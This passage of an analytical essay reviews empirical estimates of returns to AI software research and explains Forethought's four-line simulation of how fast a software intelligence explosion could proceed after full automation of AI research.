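More data would not necessarily solve the problem. If research effort and software quality both grew at exactly 10% a year for a century, the law of motion would fit the record perfectly with λ and β both at one, because the gain from more research effort would cancel the loss from harder problems. It would fit just as well with both at 0.2, because the two effects would be smaller but still cancel. We could infer from this record that r is one, but not how large each effect is.

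This matters for takeoff because p, which strongly affects the window, can't exceed λ. In computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, which includes almost every value anyone has proposed and many implausible ones. Stockfish is more informative because the number of tests rose and fell without closely following the engine's improvement. Its estimated λ is 0.39 (standard error 0.08), well below one and not far from the 0.3 that Forethought uses for p.

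In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured US research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. For output, they used total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Since the 1930s, research effort had grown 23-fold while productivity growth had slowed somewhat, so each unit of effort produced about one forty-first as much growth. With λ fixed at one, they estimated β at 3.4. The published version (2020) has a β of about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32.

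Erdil and colleagues refitted the data for 1948 to 2014 without fixing λ and found an r of about 0.25. This ratio is fairly precise, with a standard error of 0.056, if one excludes the resampled fits in which λ is negative, meaning that extra research slows progress. The separate estimates of λ and β are less precise. λ is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β is 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5. Research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data provide only about as much information for distinguishing λ from β as three independent observations would.

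The data don't rule out a λ of zero. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the record gives only weak evidence that measured research drives US productivity at all, so anyone who believes it does must have other reasons. The figure of 0.32 is therefore less secure than its frequent use suggests.

Taken at face value, returns in the wider economy are still much lower than in software. The fitted value for chess, the lowest of the five software estimates, is about three times the value for the economy. A low r also has different implications for the economy, where growth pays for more machines as well as more research. Erdil and colleagues give a simple model in which capital does the research and output is reinvested in capital. Growth in that model explodes if r plus the exponent on capital exceeds one, so with r at 0.32, an exponent above 0.68 would be enough.

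### Is chess a good stand-in for AI?

Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than the other four because its data are the best. It is also the only estimate for which Erdil and colleagues could check whether effort affects progress. Another advantage is that the chess data measure running efficiency, or how much computing time the engine needs to play at a given level. The automated loop depends on this kind of gain. The computer-vision data measure training efficiency, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how much experience a system needs.

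Forethought puts more weight on computer vision because modern AI depends on deep learning, which SAT solvers and linear programming usually don't use. Forethought says the same of the chess algorithms in the study, but this isn't entirely right, since the small neural network added to Stockfish in 2020 produced the largest jump in the record. Stockfish is still very different from the large, general models that AI companies build. Its developers pursue a single fixed goal, while AI companies want systems that can do new things.

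The standard error of 0.15 also doesn't measure how far r might differ between chess and AI. Central estimates of r range from 0.8 to 3.5 across the five kinds of software, and Bloom and colleagues' figures for other technologies vary even more. With λ fixed at one, their figures imply an r of 0.14 for one measure of corn yields (where β is 7.2) and about 5 for chip density. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 13% probability for Stockfish as the probability that AI research has returns above one.

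Computer vision is closer to modern AI, but its estimate also has weaknesses. The difference between training and running efficiency may not matter much. Forethought cites an OpenAI analysis in which running efficiency in image recognition doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. The effort data are a bigger concern, because counting authors misses changes in the average researcher's ability. It also misses the growth in computing power. Chan and colleagues argue that when software and compute improve together, estimated returns to research can include gains that only larger computers made possible. The measured r would then be higher than the r that applies once the stock of chips stops growing.

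## Estimates from AI research itself

Estimates of r for AI research fall on both sides of one, even when they start from the same rate of software improvement. Ho and Whitfill (2025) show this in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* by measuring research effort in two ways. Counting papers gives central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9, while counting one company's staff and computers gives a value just below one. Allowing for a fixed stock of chips lowers all of these values to well below one.

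### Counting papers

The paper count repeats what Erdil and colleagues did for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and adds language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For language models, software quality means training efficiency, or how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. It improves about threefold a year. For effort, Ho and Whitfill use the number of papers in OpenAlex, which for language models means papers that the database tags as both natural language processing and deep learning. They chose papers because more productive researchers publish more. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as unique authors, which is what the 2024 study counted.)

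| Field | Central r | 90% interval | 2024 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | none |

Language models have the highest central estimate and the only interval that excludes 1. But the intervals overlap a lot. Each also comes from a single average growth rate and the same Bayesian method as in 2024, so much of their precision again comes from the prior.

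λ and β are also hard to estimate separately from the data. The central estimates for the three fields average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and Chan and colleagues used these averages to calculate a 17-month takeoff. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above one unrealistic and attribute it to the lack of data, but they hope the ratio of the two is more reliable than either estimate alone.

### OpenAI's staff and computers

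Many people who train models at AI companies never publish, so Ho and Whitfill also tried a direct measure of effort: OpenAI's staff and compute since it released ChatGPT in November 2022. They then divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort, the shortcut that assumes steady progress:

r = growth of software / (w × growth of compute + (1 − w) × growth of staff)

Here w is the weight of compute in research. If markets are competitive, it equals compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. The share rises to about 75% if we count only research staff, add their equity and use a broader definition of research spending. Ho and Whitfill use the midpoint, 0.67.

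The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means a threefold increase each year. OpenAI's compute spending grew at 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold a year), while language-model software improved at 1.1. So:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Compute's share hardly matters at this step. A share of 0.59 gives 0.99 and a share of 0.75 gives 0.93.

The estimates of 1.89 and 0.96 differ almost entirely because they use different measures of effort, since the rate of software progress is about the same in both methods. OpenAI's combined inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. If the Bayesian estimate is close to a simple ratio of growth rates, as it was for computer vision in 2024, the number of language-model papers grew only about 1.8-fold a year.

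### The correction for fixed compute

An r of 0.96 or 1.89 describes what happens when all the inputs to research grow together. In a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows. As a baseline, Ho and Whitfill use a Cobb–Douglas function, the same form as Forethought's equation for research effort:

research effort = compute^0.67 × labour^0.33

Doubling labour alone now raises effort by only about 26%, so every estimate of r has to be multiplied by 0.33.

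The next table gives the corrected values and the time for a millionfold gain in software quality. The times are new calculations that use the earlier formula, a first doubling of eleven days and p = 0.3.

| Basis of the estimate | r, all inputs growing | Millionfold gain | r, compute fixed | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model papers | 1.89 | 3.5 months | 0.63 | 2.5 years |
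| Computer-vision papers | 1.26 | 5.1 months | 0.42 | 29 years |
| Reinforcement-learning papers | 1.2 | 5.5 months | 0.4 | 44 years |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 8.2 months | 0.32 | about 400 years |

Before the correction, some of the four estimates imply that software progress explodes and others that it fizzles, but the takeoff durations they imply differ by less than five months. After the correction, all four imply that it fizzles, and the durations range from a few years to centuries. The time to reach a smaller gain is much less sensitive to r. For example, a thousandfold gain takes 7 months at an r of 0.63 and 4.6 years at 0.32.

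The estimates depend heavily on compute's share of spending. For language models, two shares drawn from the same company's accounts give very different results. A share of 0.59 gives a corrected r of 0.77 and a window of 14 months, while a share of 0.75 gives a corrected r of 0.47 and a window of 12 years.

The correction could also be too small. It assumes the number of papers tracks all research effort, including experiments. If it tracks only the number of researchers, and compute grew faster than that, dividing by three isn't enough. The Cobb–Douglas form also always lets extra labour partly make up for missing compute, which a stronger bottleneck would not.

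### Research that the counts leave out

Both measures of effort leave out research done elsewhere. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, uses residual connections, which let information skip layers. That idea draws heavily on work in computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. OpenAI also uses academic research by people who aren't on its payroll.

Leaving out this work probably makes the estimate of r too low. Academic labour and compute have likely grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the growth rate of research effort. The same software progress would then imply higher returns. Ho and Whitfill note, however, that ideas from outside the companies may be less useful because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models.

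The choice of whom to count can change r severalfold. Tadepalli puts staff growth at the leading AI companies at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold a year), but reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. At Tadepalli's central rate of efficiency growth, 0.92, r is 1.07 using the leading companies' staff growth and 4.4 using the sector's. The higher value would be right only if people across the sector contributed to the best models as much as those at the leading companies do, which seems unlikely.

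### How fast is software improving?

Ho and Whitfill have only an average rate of software progress, so they treat it as constant. They consider the evidence for this weak, and suspect that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The assumption could make their estimate of r too high or too low. Software progress takes time to respond to faster input growth, so if OpenAI's inputs have recently accelerated, the ratio understates r. In Stockfish, the opposite problem made the ratio nearly three times too high.

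The threefold rate may be much too low. It covers pre-training, in which a language model first learns from large amounts of text, but omits improvements in post-training, which turns that model into a useful assistant or reasoner. In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), Anson Ho collects estimates with central values from 3-fold to 20-fold a year and error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Early reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. Ho's best guess for all software progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

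Revising the annual gain from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles r. Ho expects a "several-fold" increase, but r depends on the logarithm of the annual gain. With OpenAI's inputs, r rises from 0.96 to 2.0, and the correction for fixed compute lowers the 2.0 to 0.66. Ho's interval for the rate of progress gives an r of 0.6 to 3.4 before the correction and 0.2 to 1.1 after it.

Other errors make software progress look too fast. Developers can tune a model to do well on standard tests without making it equally good at other work. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the larger model. But researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so they record a large gain in efficiency even though someone had to train the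 large model first.

Whitfill found another problem in an estimate that Ho co-authored. The estimate assumed that software was equally good at every company at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth rate much higher or lower, in one case by a factor of nine.

### Gains that came with larger computers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that larger computers inflate measured software progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, and compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. They measured training compute in FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

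The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM for the same performance at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. The measured benefit of this one invention kept growing as companies bought more chips.

A historical estimate of r counts this growing benefit as a result of research effort, even though the benefit depends on buying more chips. A more careful version of the calculation gives a total efficiency gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.2-fold a year. According to Tadepalli, scale-dependent changes account for 2,700-fold of this. The remaining gain is 2.6-fold over eleven years, or about 9% a year. Dividing that growth rate by the 0.86 for company staff gives an r of only 0.10.

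However, an r of 0.10 probably underestimates the returns during a software explosion. Automated researchers would start with very large computers, so a new design that works best at that scale would deliver its full benefit at once. Progress has also been fast at a fixed, small scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Neither the switch from LSTMs to Transformers nor growth in the target's scale can explain this, because GPT-2 was already a small Transformer and the target stayed the same.

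Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10^18 FLOP in their experiments, so they had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. They did not test post-training, and they took their estimate of the gains from better data from earlier work. Ho thinks better data may account for much of recent progress, since models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If those gains don't depend on scale, this objection to high values of r is much weaker.

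Ho weighed the faster estimates of progress against these scale-dependent gains and came to consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, but did not rule it out.

### What should software quality measure?

So far, A has meant training efficiency, because most of the data are about training. The feedback loop depends instead on how much research labour AI systems can supply. Suppose that labour grows as A^c. Repeating the earlier algebra gives:

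growth rate of A ∝ A^(cλ − β)

The threshold is now at c × λ/β = 1, so a historical estimate of r has to be multiplied by c. If A is running efficiency, c is 1, because the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. If A is training efficiency, c depends on how much better a model gets when trained with twice the effective compute, and how much that improvement contributes to research. The language-model estimate of 1.89 becomes 0.95 if c is 0.5 and 3.8 if c is 2.

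Measuring running efficiency directly would avoid the conversion. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues infer it from the falling price of reaching a given test score. Cheaper chips and changes in companies' profit margins also affect prices. To limit these effects, the researchers adjust for hardware and look at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the remaining improvement was 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold).

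Tadepalli combines this rate with three rates for training efficiency. The r column below is a new calculation that divides each growth rate by 0.86, the figure for company staff.

| Measure of software quality | Improvement per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Running efficiency, open-weight language models | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training efficiency, language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training efficiency, image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
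| Training efficiency, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives running efficiency half the weight and the others a sixth each. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The model leaves out compute for experiments. Dividing by Ho and Whitfill's combined growth of staff and compute instead would lower the central value to 0.80, or 0.27 after their correction.

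Developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a smaller one for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction achieved this way takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. A fixed stock of chips would therefore limit this gain too.

Neither kind of efficiency measures what most people mean by AI getting smarter. Ho and Whitfill point out that measuring intelligence instead could raise or lower r. Intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r, but a small gain in intelligence might help research a great deal, which would raise it.

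Tadepalli tries to measure capability separately, using the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of the test tasks that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting estimate of returns to capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Unlike r, this estimate indicates whether AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't hold research back.

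In Tadepalli's model, a software explosion requires both returns to exceed one. They do in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software explodes, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined.

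### Converting training efficiency into research labour

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a separate estimate that includes an explicit value for c. Greenblatt starts from language-model software improving about 3.5-fold a year, compute growing fourfold and the research workforce doubling. To allow for the stepping-on-toes effect, Greenblatt treats a doubled workforce as equivalent to the original workforce working 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7).

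For the weight of compute, Greenblatt relied on guesses and informal polling about how much slower researchers would be with a tenth of the compute. The answer was about 2.5 times, which implies a weight of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. After a reader found a mistake in the first version, the calculation became:

r = 0.6 × ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.90

If software improves fourfold a year, r is 0.99. These values already include the correction for fixed compute, so they can be compared with Ho and Whitfill's 0.32 for OpenAI. Much of the difference comes from the weight given to compute. Using Greenblatt's 0.4 in Ho and Whitfill's calculation would double their result to 0.64.

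Greenblatt then asked how much research labour a doubling of training efficiency is worth. Greenblatt guessed that it is about as hard to achieve as a 2.4-fold (2^1.25) cut in running costs. The saving pays for more copies of the AI, which count with an exponent of 0.7 because they work in parallel. Cheaper models also tend to be faster, with speed rising roughly as the cube root of the saving. Speed carries an additional exponent of 0.3, since it avoids the penalty for parallel work. Altogether:

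c = 1.25 × 0.7 + 1.25 × 1/3 × 0.3 = 1

Under these guesses, doubling training efficiency doubles research labour. Greenblatt raised c to 1.1, which raises r from 0.90 to 0.99, because developers could also work directly on speed or on the quality of the model's thinking.

Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that this largely ignores the benefit of smarter AI. He thought a doubling of training efficiency was equivalent to about two doublings of labour, and Greenblatt came to agree that c was probably closer to two. A c of two would make r 1.8. But Davidson was counting parallel labour, and with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.7 for parallel work, two doublings count as only 1.4, which makes r about 1.26. With the values of D and p used above, a millionfold gain takes 9.4 months at an r of 0.90 and about five months at 1.26.

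After the exchange, Greenblatt raised his probability that a large software explosion is feasible from roughly 50% to perhaps 60%. "Large" here means that software progress gets more than 500-fold ahead of its previous trend.

Greenblatt and Davidson also discussed λ. Davidson suggested about 0.4 and Greenblatt about 0.55. Greenblatt objected that at 0.4, a thousand researchers would achieve only as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast. That value seemed more plausible for smaller changes, such as from a hundred researchers to a thousand. Davidson's figure may also include some of the effect of limited compute. Both guesses are far below the 1.40 from the paper counts. A lower λ makes the window less sensitive to r.

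### Measuring the loop at today's companies

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback from AI to AI research as it happens, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. In their model, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, although the figure has been rising.

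The 9% isn't evidence that r is below one, because people still do much of the research, while r describes a loop in which AI does all of it. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much an increase in AI capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress.

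## Forethought's simulation of progress after full automation

The value of r is uncertain, so a forecast has to allow for a range of values. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden did this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025), the source of the duration formula above. They chose ranges for r and three other inputs, repeatedly drew values at random, and recorded how much AI progress followed full automation. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI improving its own software would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

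### Four lines of code

The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. D is the length of the current doubling, and M is the number of doublings between the first fully automated systems and the effective limit:

next software level = 2 × software level

next time = time + D

next D = D × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = r − (starting r)/M

The first three lines repeat the calculation for constant r. In the fourth, r falls by the same amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit.

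| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the effective limit, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the limit has a uniform distribution. The other three inputs have log-uniform distributions, so r is as likely to start between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6, because both ranges span a factor of three. No run starts with r below 0.4, so the simulation excludes the estimate of 0.32 that Ho and Whitfill get from OpenAI's accounts after allowing for fixed compute.

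The simulation draws r and p separately, although β links them. Forethought argues that this is reasonable because the historical evidence is about r. If r is known to be 2, for example, a higher p implies a higher β.

Forethought measures its results in years of overall AI progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace. It assumes that software and compute each supplied half of that progress, so two years' worth of software gains alone count as one year of overall progress. At one doubling every three months, that is eight doublings. Effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) has grown about tenfold a year, so a limit 11 orders of magnitude away is 11 years away at the recent pace, or 88 doublings.

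### The starting pace and the limit

Full automation could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million much better ones. Forethought's simulation assumes 30 equally capable systems per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900, but progress speeds up by far less because compute for experiments doesn't grow.

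Five AI researchers who considered this scenario in a survey gave answers that imply software progress would be about 10 times faster when asked for a total, and 28 times faster when asked about each source of improvement separately. The forecast *AI 2027* calculated a speed-up of 21 from researchers' estimates of how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down. Forethought's own equation gives 15. In this equation, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace 2.8-fold, since they duplicate some of each other's work, and having them think 30 times as fast raises it another 5.5-fold.

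The paper's median of 8 is lower than all of these because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements. It is also close to the speed-up implied by p, since 900^p is 7.7 when p is 0.3. But 900^p is only 2.8 at the lowest p in the range and 59 at the highest, so a high p should go with a large initial speed-up. The simulation draws the two separately, and linking them would make its fastest runs even faster.

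The median p is the product of λ = 0.6 and a weight of 0.5 for labour. Forethought knows of no good evidence for that value of λ.

Evidence is also scarce for the effective limit. Forethought starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of 10^24 arithmetic operations. If training the first fully automated researchers takes 10^28, their training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Forethought widens this to between two and six, then lists ways to learn more efficiently than people do:

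| Source of further gains | Guessed improvement |
|---|---|
| Much more data relative to the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better basic learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
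| Faster and richer communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low guesses multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to 14. Forethought cuts the high end to 10 because 14 seems extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The largest historical gain that Forethought cites is 2 orders of magnitude in three years, for GPT-2.

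### How 1.4 becomes 1.2

The median r starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision by Erdil and colleagues. Forethought then makes five adjustments:

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves too | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
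| Returns worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment converts training efficiency into research labour. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a model with twice the effective compute. The model is more capable, and Forethought estimates that it also takes about 1.4 times less compute to run than a model trained with that much physical compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that these two gains together are worth 1.7 doublings of labour, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought gives the experiments more weight and uses 2.

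The increase for post-training covers gains that the vision data don't include, such as those from fine-tuning and better prompting. Forethought notes that these gains may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

Forethought deducts only a quarter of r for fixed compute, while Ho and Whitfill's correction for the same purpose removed two-thirds. Forethought argues that companies can't run more of the most important experiments than before, because these are nearly as large as the training runs for the best models, which have grown along with the supply of chips.

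To remove gains that depended on ever larger computers, Forethought compares two estimates of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months by Epoch AI's method and every 16 months in an OpenAI analysis that held performance fixed.

The last adjustment applies the rule that r falls steadily to zero at the limit. The limit is about ten orders of magnitude away, so an r of 1.7 falls by 0.17 per order of magnitude. Forethought expects three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which would lower r by about 0.5. If full automation came after only one order of magnitude, r would still be about 1.5.

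Each of the five adjustments moves r by more than 0.2, the gap between its final value and one, so a modest change to a single step can decide whether the median run accelerates. If Forethought had relied only on the machine-learning experiments and used 1.7 instead of 2 in the first step, r would end at 1.02. With 2.5, from the studies of people, it would end at 1.5. Leaving out the adjustment for post-training gives 0.83, and leaving out the correction for the scale of hardware gives 2.1.

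Davidson later found a reason to doubt the first step. The paper's median values imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes researchers' progress about 4 times faster. When he estimated the same effect from a survey of researchers at AI companies, he got only 2.2 times. He suggested that he might have given too much weight to gains in capability.

As a check, Forethought estimates r from running efficiency alone, which avoids converting capability into labour. It lowers 1.4 to about 1, because running efficiency improves more slowly than training efficiency, and then raises it to between 1 and 2 to account for post-training. Forethought concludes that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without gains in capability. However, the check leaves out all three downward adjustments in its main estimate. Applying them in the same proportions would reduce the range to between 0.3 and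 0.6, so the check supports an r above 1 much less than it appears to.

### Where the 60% comes from

Forethought puts the chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up, at least for a while, at about 60%. This follows directly from the range for r. In a log-uniform distribution, the probability of a value above one is the share of the range, measured in logarithms, that lies above one:

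ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4) = ln 3.6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.58

Forethought set the ends of the range by dividing and multiplying the median by three, so this probability depends on the chain of adjustments and on that factor of three, not on the simulation.

The probability depends less on the factor than on the median. It is 54% with a median of 1.2 and a factor of ten, and 74% with a median of 1.7 (the value before the last adjustment) and a factor of three. With a median of 1.02, it is 51%.

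### What a falling r does

In the simulation, r falls linearly with each doubling, from its starting value at full automation to zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below one after a sixth of the doublings, or about 15 if the limit is 88 doublings away. Progress then slows, even though most of the doublings are still to come.

A higher starting value keeps r above one for longer. r falls below one after 58% of the available doublings if it starts at 2.4, and after 72% if it starts at 3.6. But a higher r also falls faster, because each doubling removes a fixed share of the starting value. Forethought illustrates the effect with runs that start at 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4. The table below compares a falling r with a constant r for these three starting values. It is a new calculation, with the other inputs at their medians.

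| r at the start | 20 doublings, constant r | 20 doublings, falling r | 48 doublings, constant r | 48 doublings, falling r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.2 years | 5.0 years | 160 years | about 50,000 years |
| 1.2 | 5.5 months | 6.1 months | 8.9 months | 2.2 years |
| 2.4 | 3.0 months | 3.1 months | 3.3 months | 3.6 months |

Twenty doublings produce the millionfold gain used above. Forty-eight doublings correspond to six years of progress, Forethought's rough estimate of the gap between the first fully automated researchers and a superintelligent AI researcher. *AI 2027* defines a superintelligent AI researcher as a system whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that human's lead over the median researcher.

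At the median r, assuming that r falls rather than stays constant adds less than three weeks to the time needed for a millionfold gain, but triples the time needed to reach a superintelligent researcher.

In the median run, the pace of progress also changes much less than the word "explosion" suggests. Software progress starts at 8 times its recent pace, peaks at nearly 11 times and then slows. In the first year, software doubles about 35 times, equivalent to 4.4 years of overall progress. Most of this gain comes from the initial speed-up, since a run with r fixed at one would still produce four years of progress.

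In the run that starts at 2.4, the first year brings 10.3 years of progress out of a possible 11, and software at its fastest doubles about every five hours. Progress can become this fast because the simulation has no minimum time for an experiment or a training run. In the run that starts at 0.6, the first year still brings 1.5 years of progress.

Nobody has tested the assumption that returns fall in a straight line. Forethought says they might fall much sooner if further progress needs experiments larger than the available computers can run, or they might not fall much until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

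### Results

Forethought reports the following probabilities and warns readers to take at most one significant figure seriously:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Two-thirds of the runs that fit ten years of progress into one year also fit it into four months, so very large gains in this model usually come in a burst rather than through steady rapid progress. But 43% of runs never produce three years of progress in a year.

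To give a sense of scale, Forethought notes that GPT-2 came three years before the first ChatGPT, which came three years before the reasoning model o3. Drawing on an estimate by Greenblatt, it suggests that six years of progress might turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

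The broad conclusion is that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster than before and might be more than 10 times faster, but would not be 30 times faster without a fundamentally new approach to AI. This upper bound holds because 30 years of progress at the recent pace would take 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, and the simulation never allows more than 16.

Forethought's forecast falls between earlier ones. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated it as plausible that AI could go from human-level to superintelligent in days or weeks, while Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubted that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress. Forethought gives very roughly a 20% chance that progress would be faster than in the median forecast of *AI 2027*.

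In the online discussion of Forethought's paper, Lukas Finnveden worked out which assumptions produce the two headline results. Three years of progress in one year is 24 doublings. With r constant at one, this requires an initial speed-up of more than 6, and the median initial speed-up is 8. The required speed-up falls as r rises, so the probability is a little above 50%. Letting r fall over time lowers the probability by only 5 to 10 percentage points, because the 24 doublings usually end well before the limit.

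For ten years in one year, the limit and the fall in r matter much more. Finnveden changed the settings and found these probabilities:

| Version of the model | At least 10 years of progress within one year |
|---|---|
| No limit, so r stays constant | about 60% |
| r starts at 3.6, with the usual limit and falling r | about 60% |
| r stays constant until software reaches the limit | 33% |
| Forethought's published version | 18% |

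With no limit, the probability is roughly the chance that r exceeds one. When r starts at 3.6, the probability is roughly the chance that the limit is more than ten years away. The chance that both conditions hold is about a third. The gradual fall in r then cuts this by almost half, because progress slows long before it reaches the limit.

Davidson agreed with the analysis but thought the true probability might be lower. He argued that even if r were 4 today, it could fall below one after a few orders of magnitude of improvement, whereas the model would keep it above one until software was close to the limit.

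### Retraining and a gradual start

Forethought tests two changes to the model. The first accounts for the time it takes to train each new AI system. If progress accelerates while training runs stay the same length, training time eventually limits how fast AI can improve. Developers can avoid this by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making AI more capable.

Forethought assumes that training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and that each halving uses up one doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, it doubles after every six. The same rule makes a slowdown more gradual, because developers have time for longer training runs when progress is slow.

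The second change replaces the sudden speed-up with a gradual one. AI first makes research 10% faster, and the boost grows over five years to its full size, a factor of between 2 and 32. This version starts before full automation, when software is less advanced, so Forethought raises the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moves the limit three orders of magnitude further away.

| Version | 3 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in one year | 10 years in four months |
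|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, run for comparison | 56% | 41% | 17% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With a gradual start | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

Retraining makes almost no difference. Two runs of the standard model differ by a percentage point (56% here and 57% in the main results), so the small increases may be due to chance.

The gradual start nearly doubles the probability of ten years of progress in one year, even though spreading out the speed-up should make takeoff less abrupt. Forethought attributes the increase to the higher r and more distant limit in that version. Davidson added in the online discussion that the gradual version gives a slower takeoff when run with all the original inputs. The comparison therefore mainly tests the inputs, and it suggests that the probability of extreme outcomes depends on them much more than the 57% does.

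### False precision

The main criticism in the discussion of Forethought's paper was that its equations and probabilities make guesses look like evidence. One reader asked why better learning algorithms should bring gains of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits hardly restrict this number. The reader also doubted that the opinions of five AI company employees were a sound basis for estimating the initial speed-up, and worried that people who didn't read the whole paper would overestimate how much evidence supported its forecast.

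Davidson replied that the model has only four lines, and that most of the paper tries to estimate the inputs in several ways. Writing down exact values lets others see how the conclusions follow and replace any number they reject. The paper calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers". After the exchange, Davidson removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper estimates and added more warnings about guesswork.

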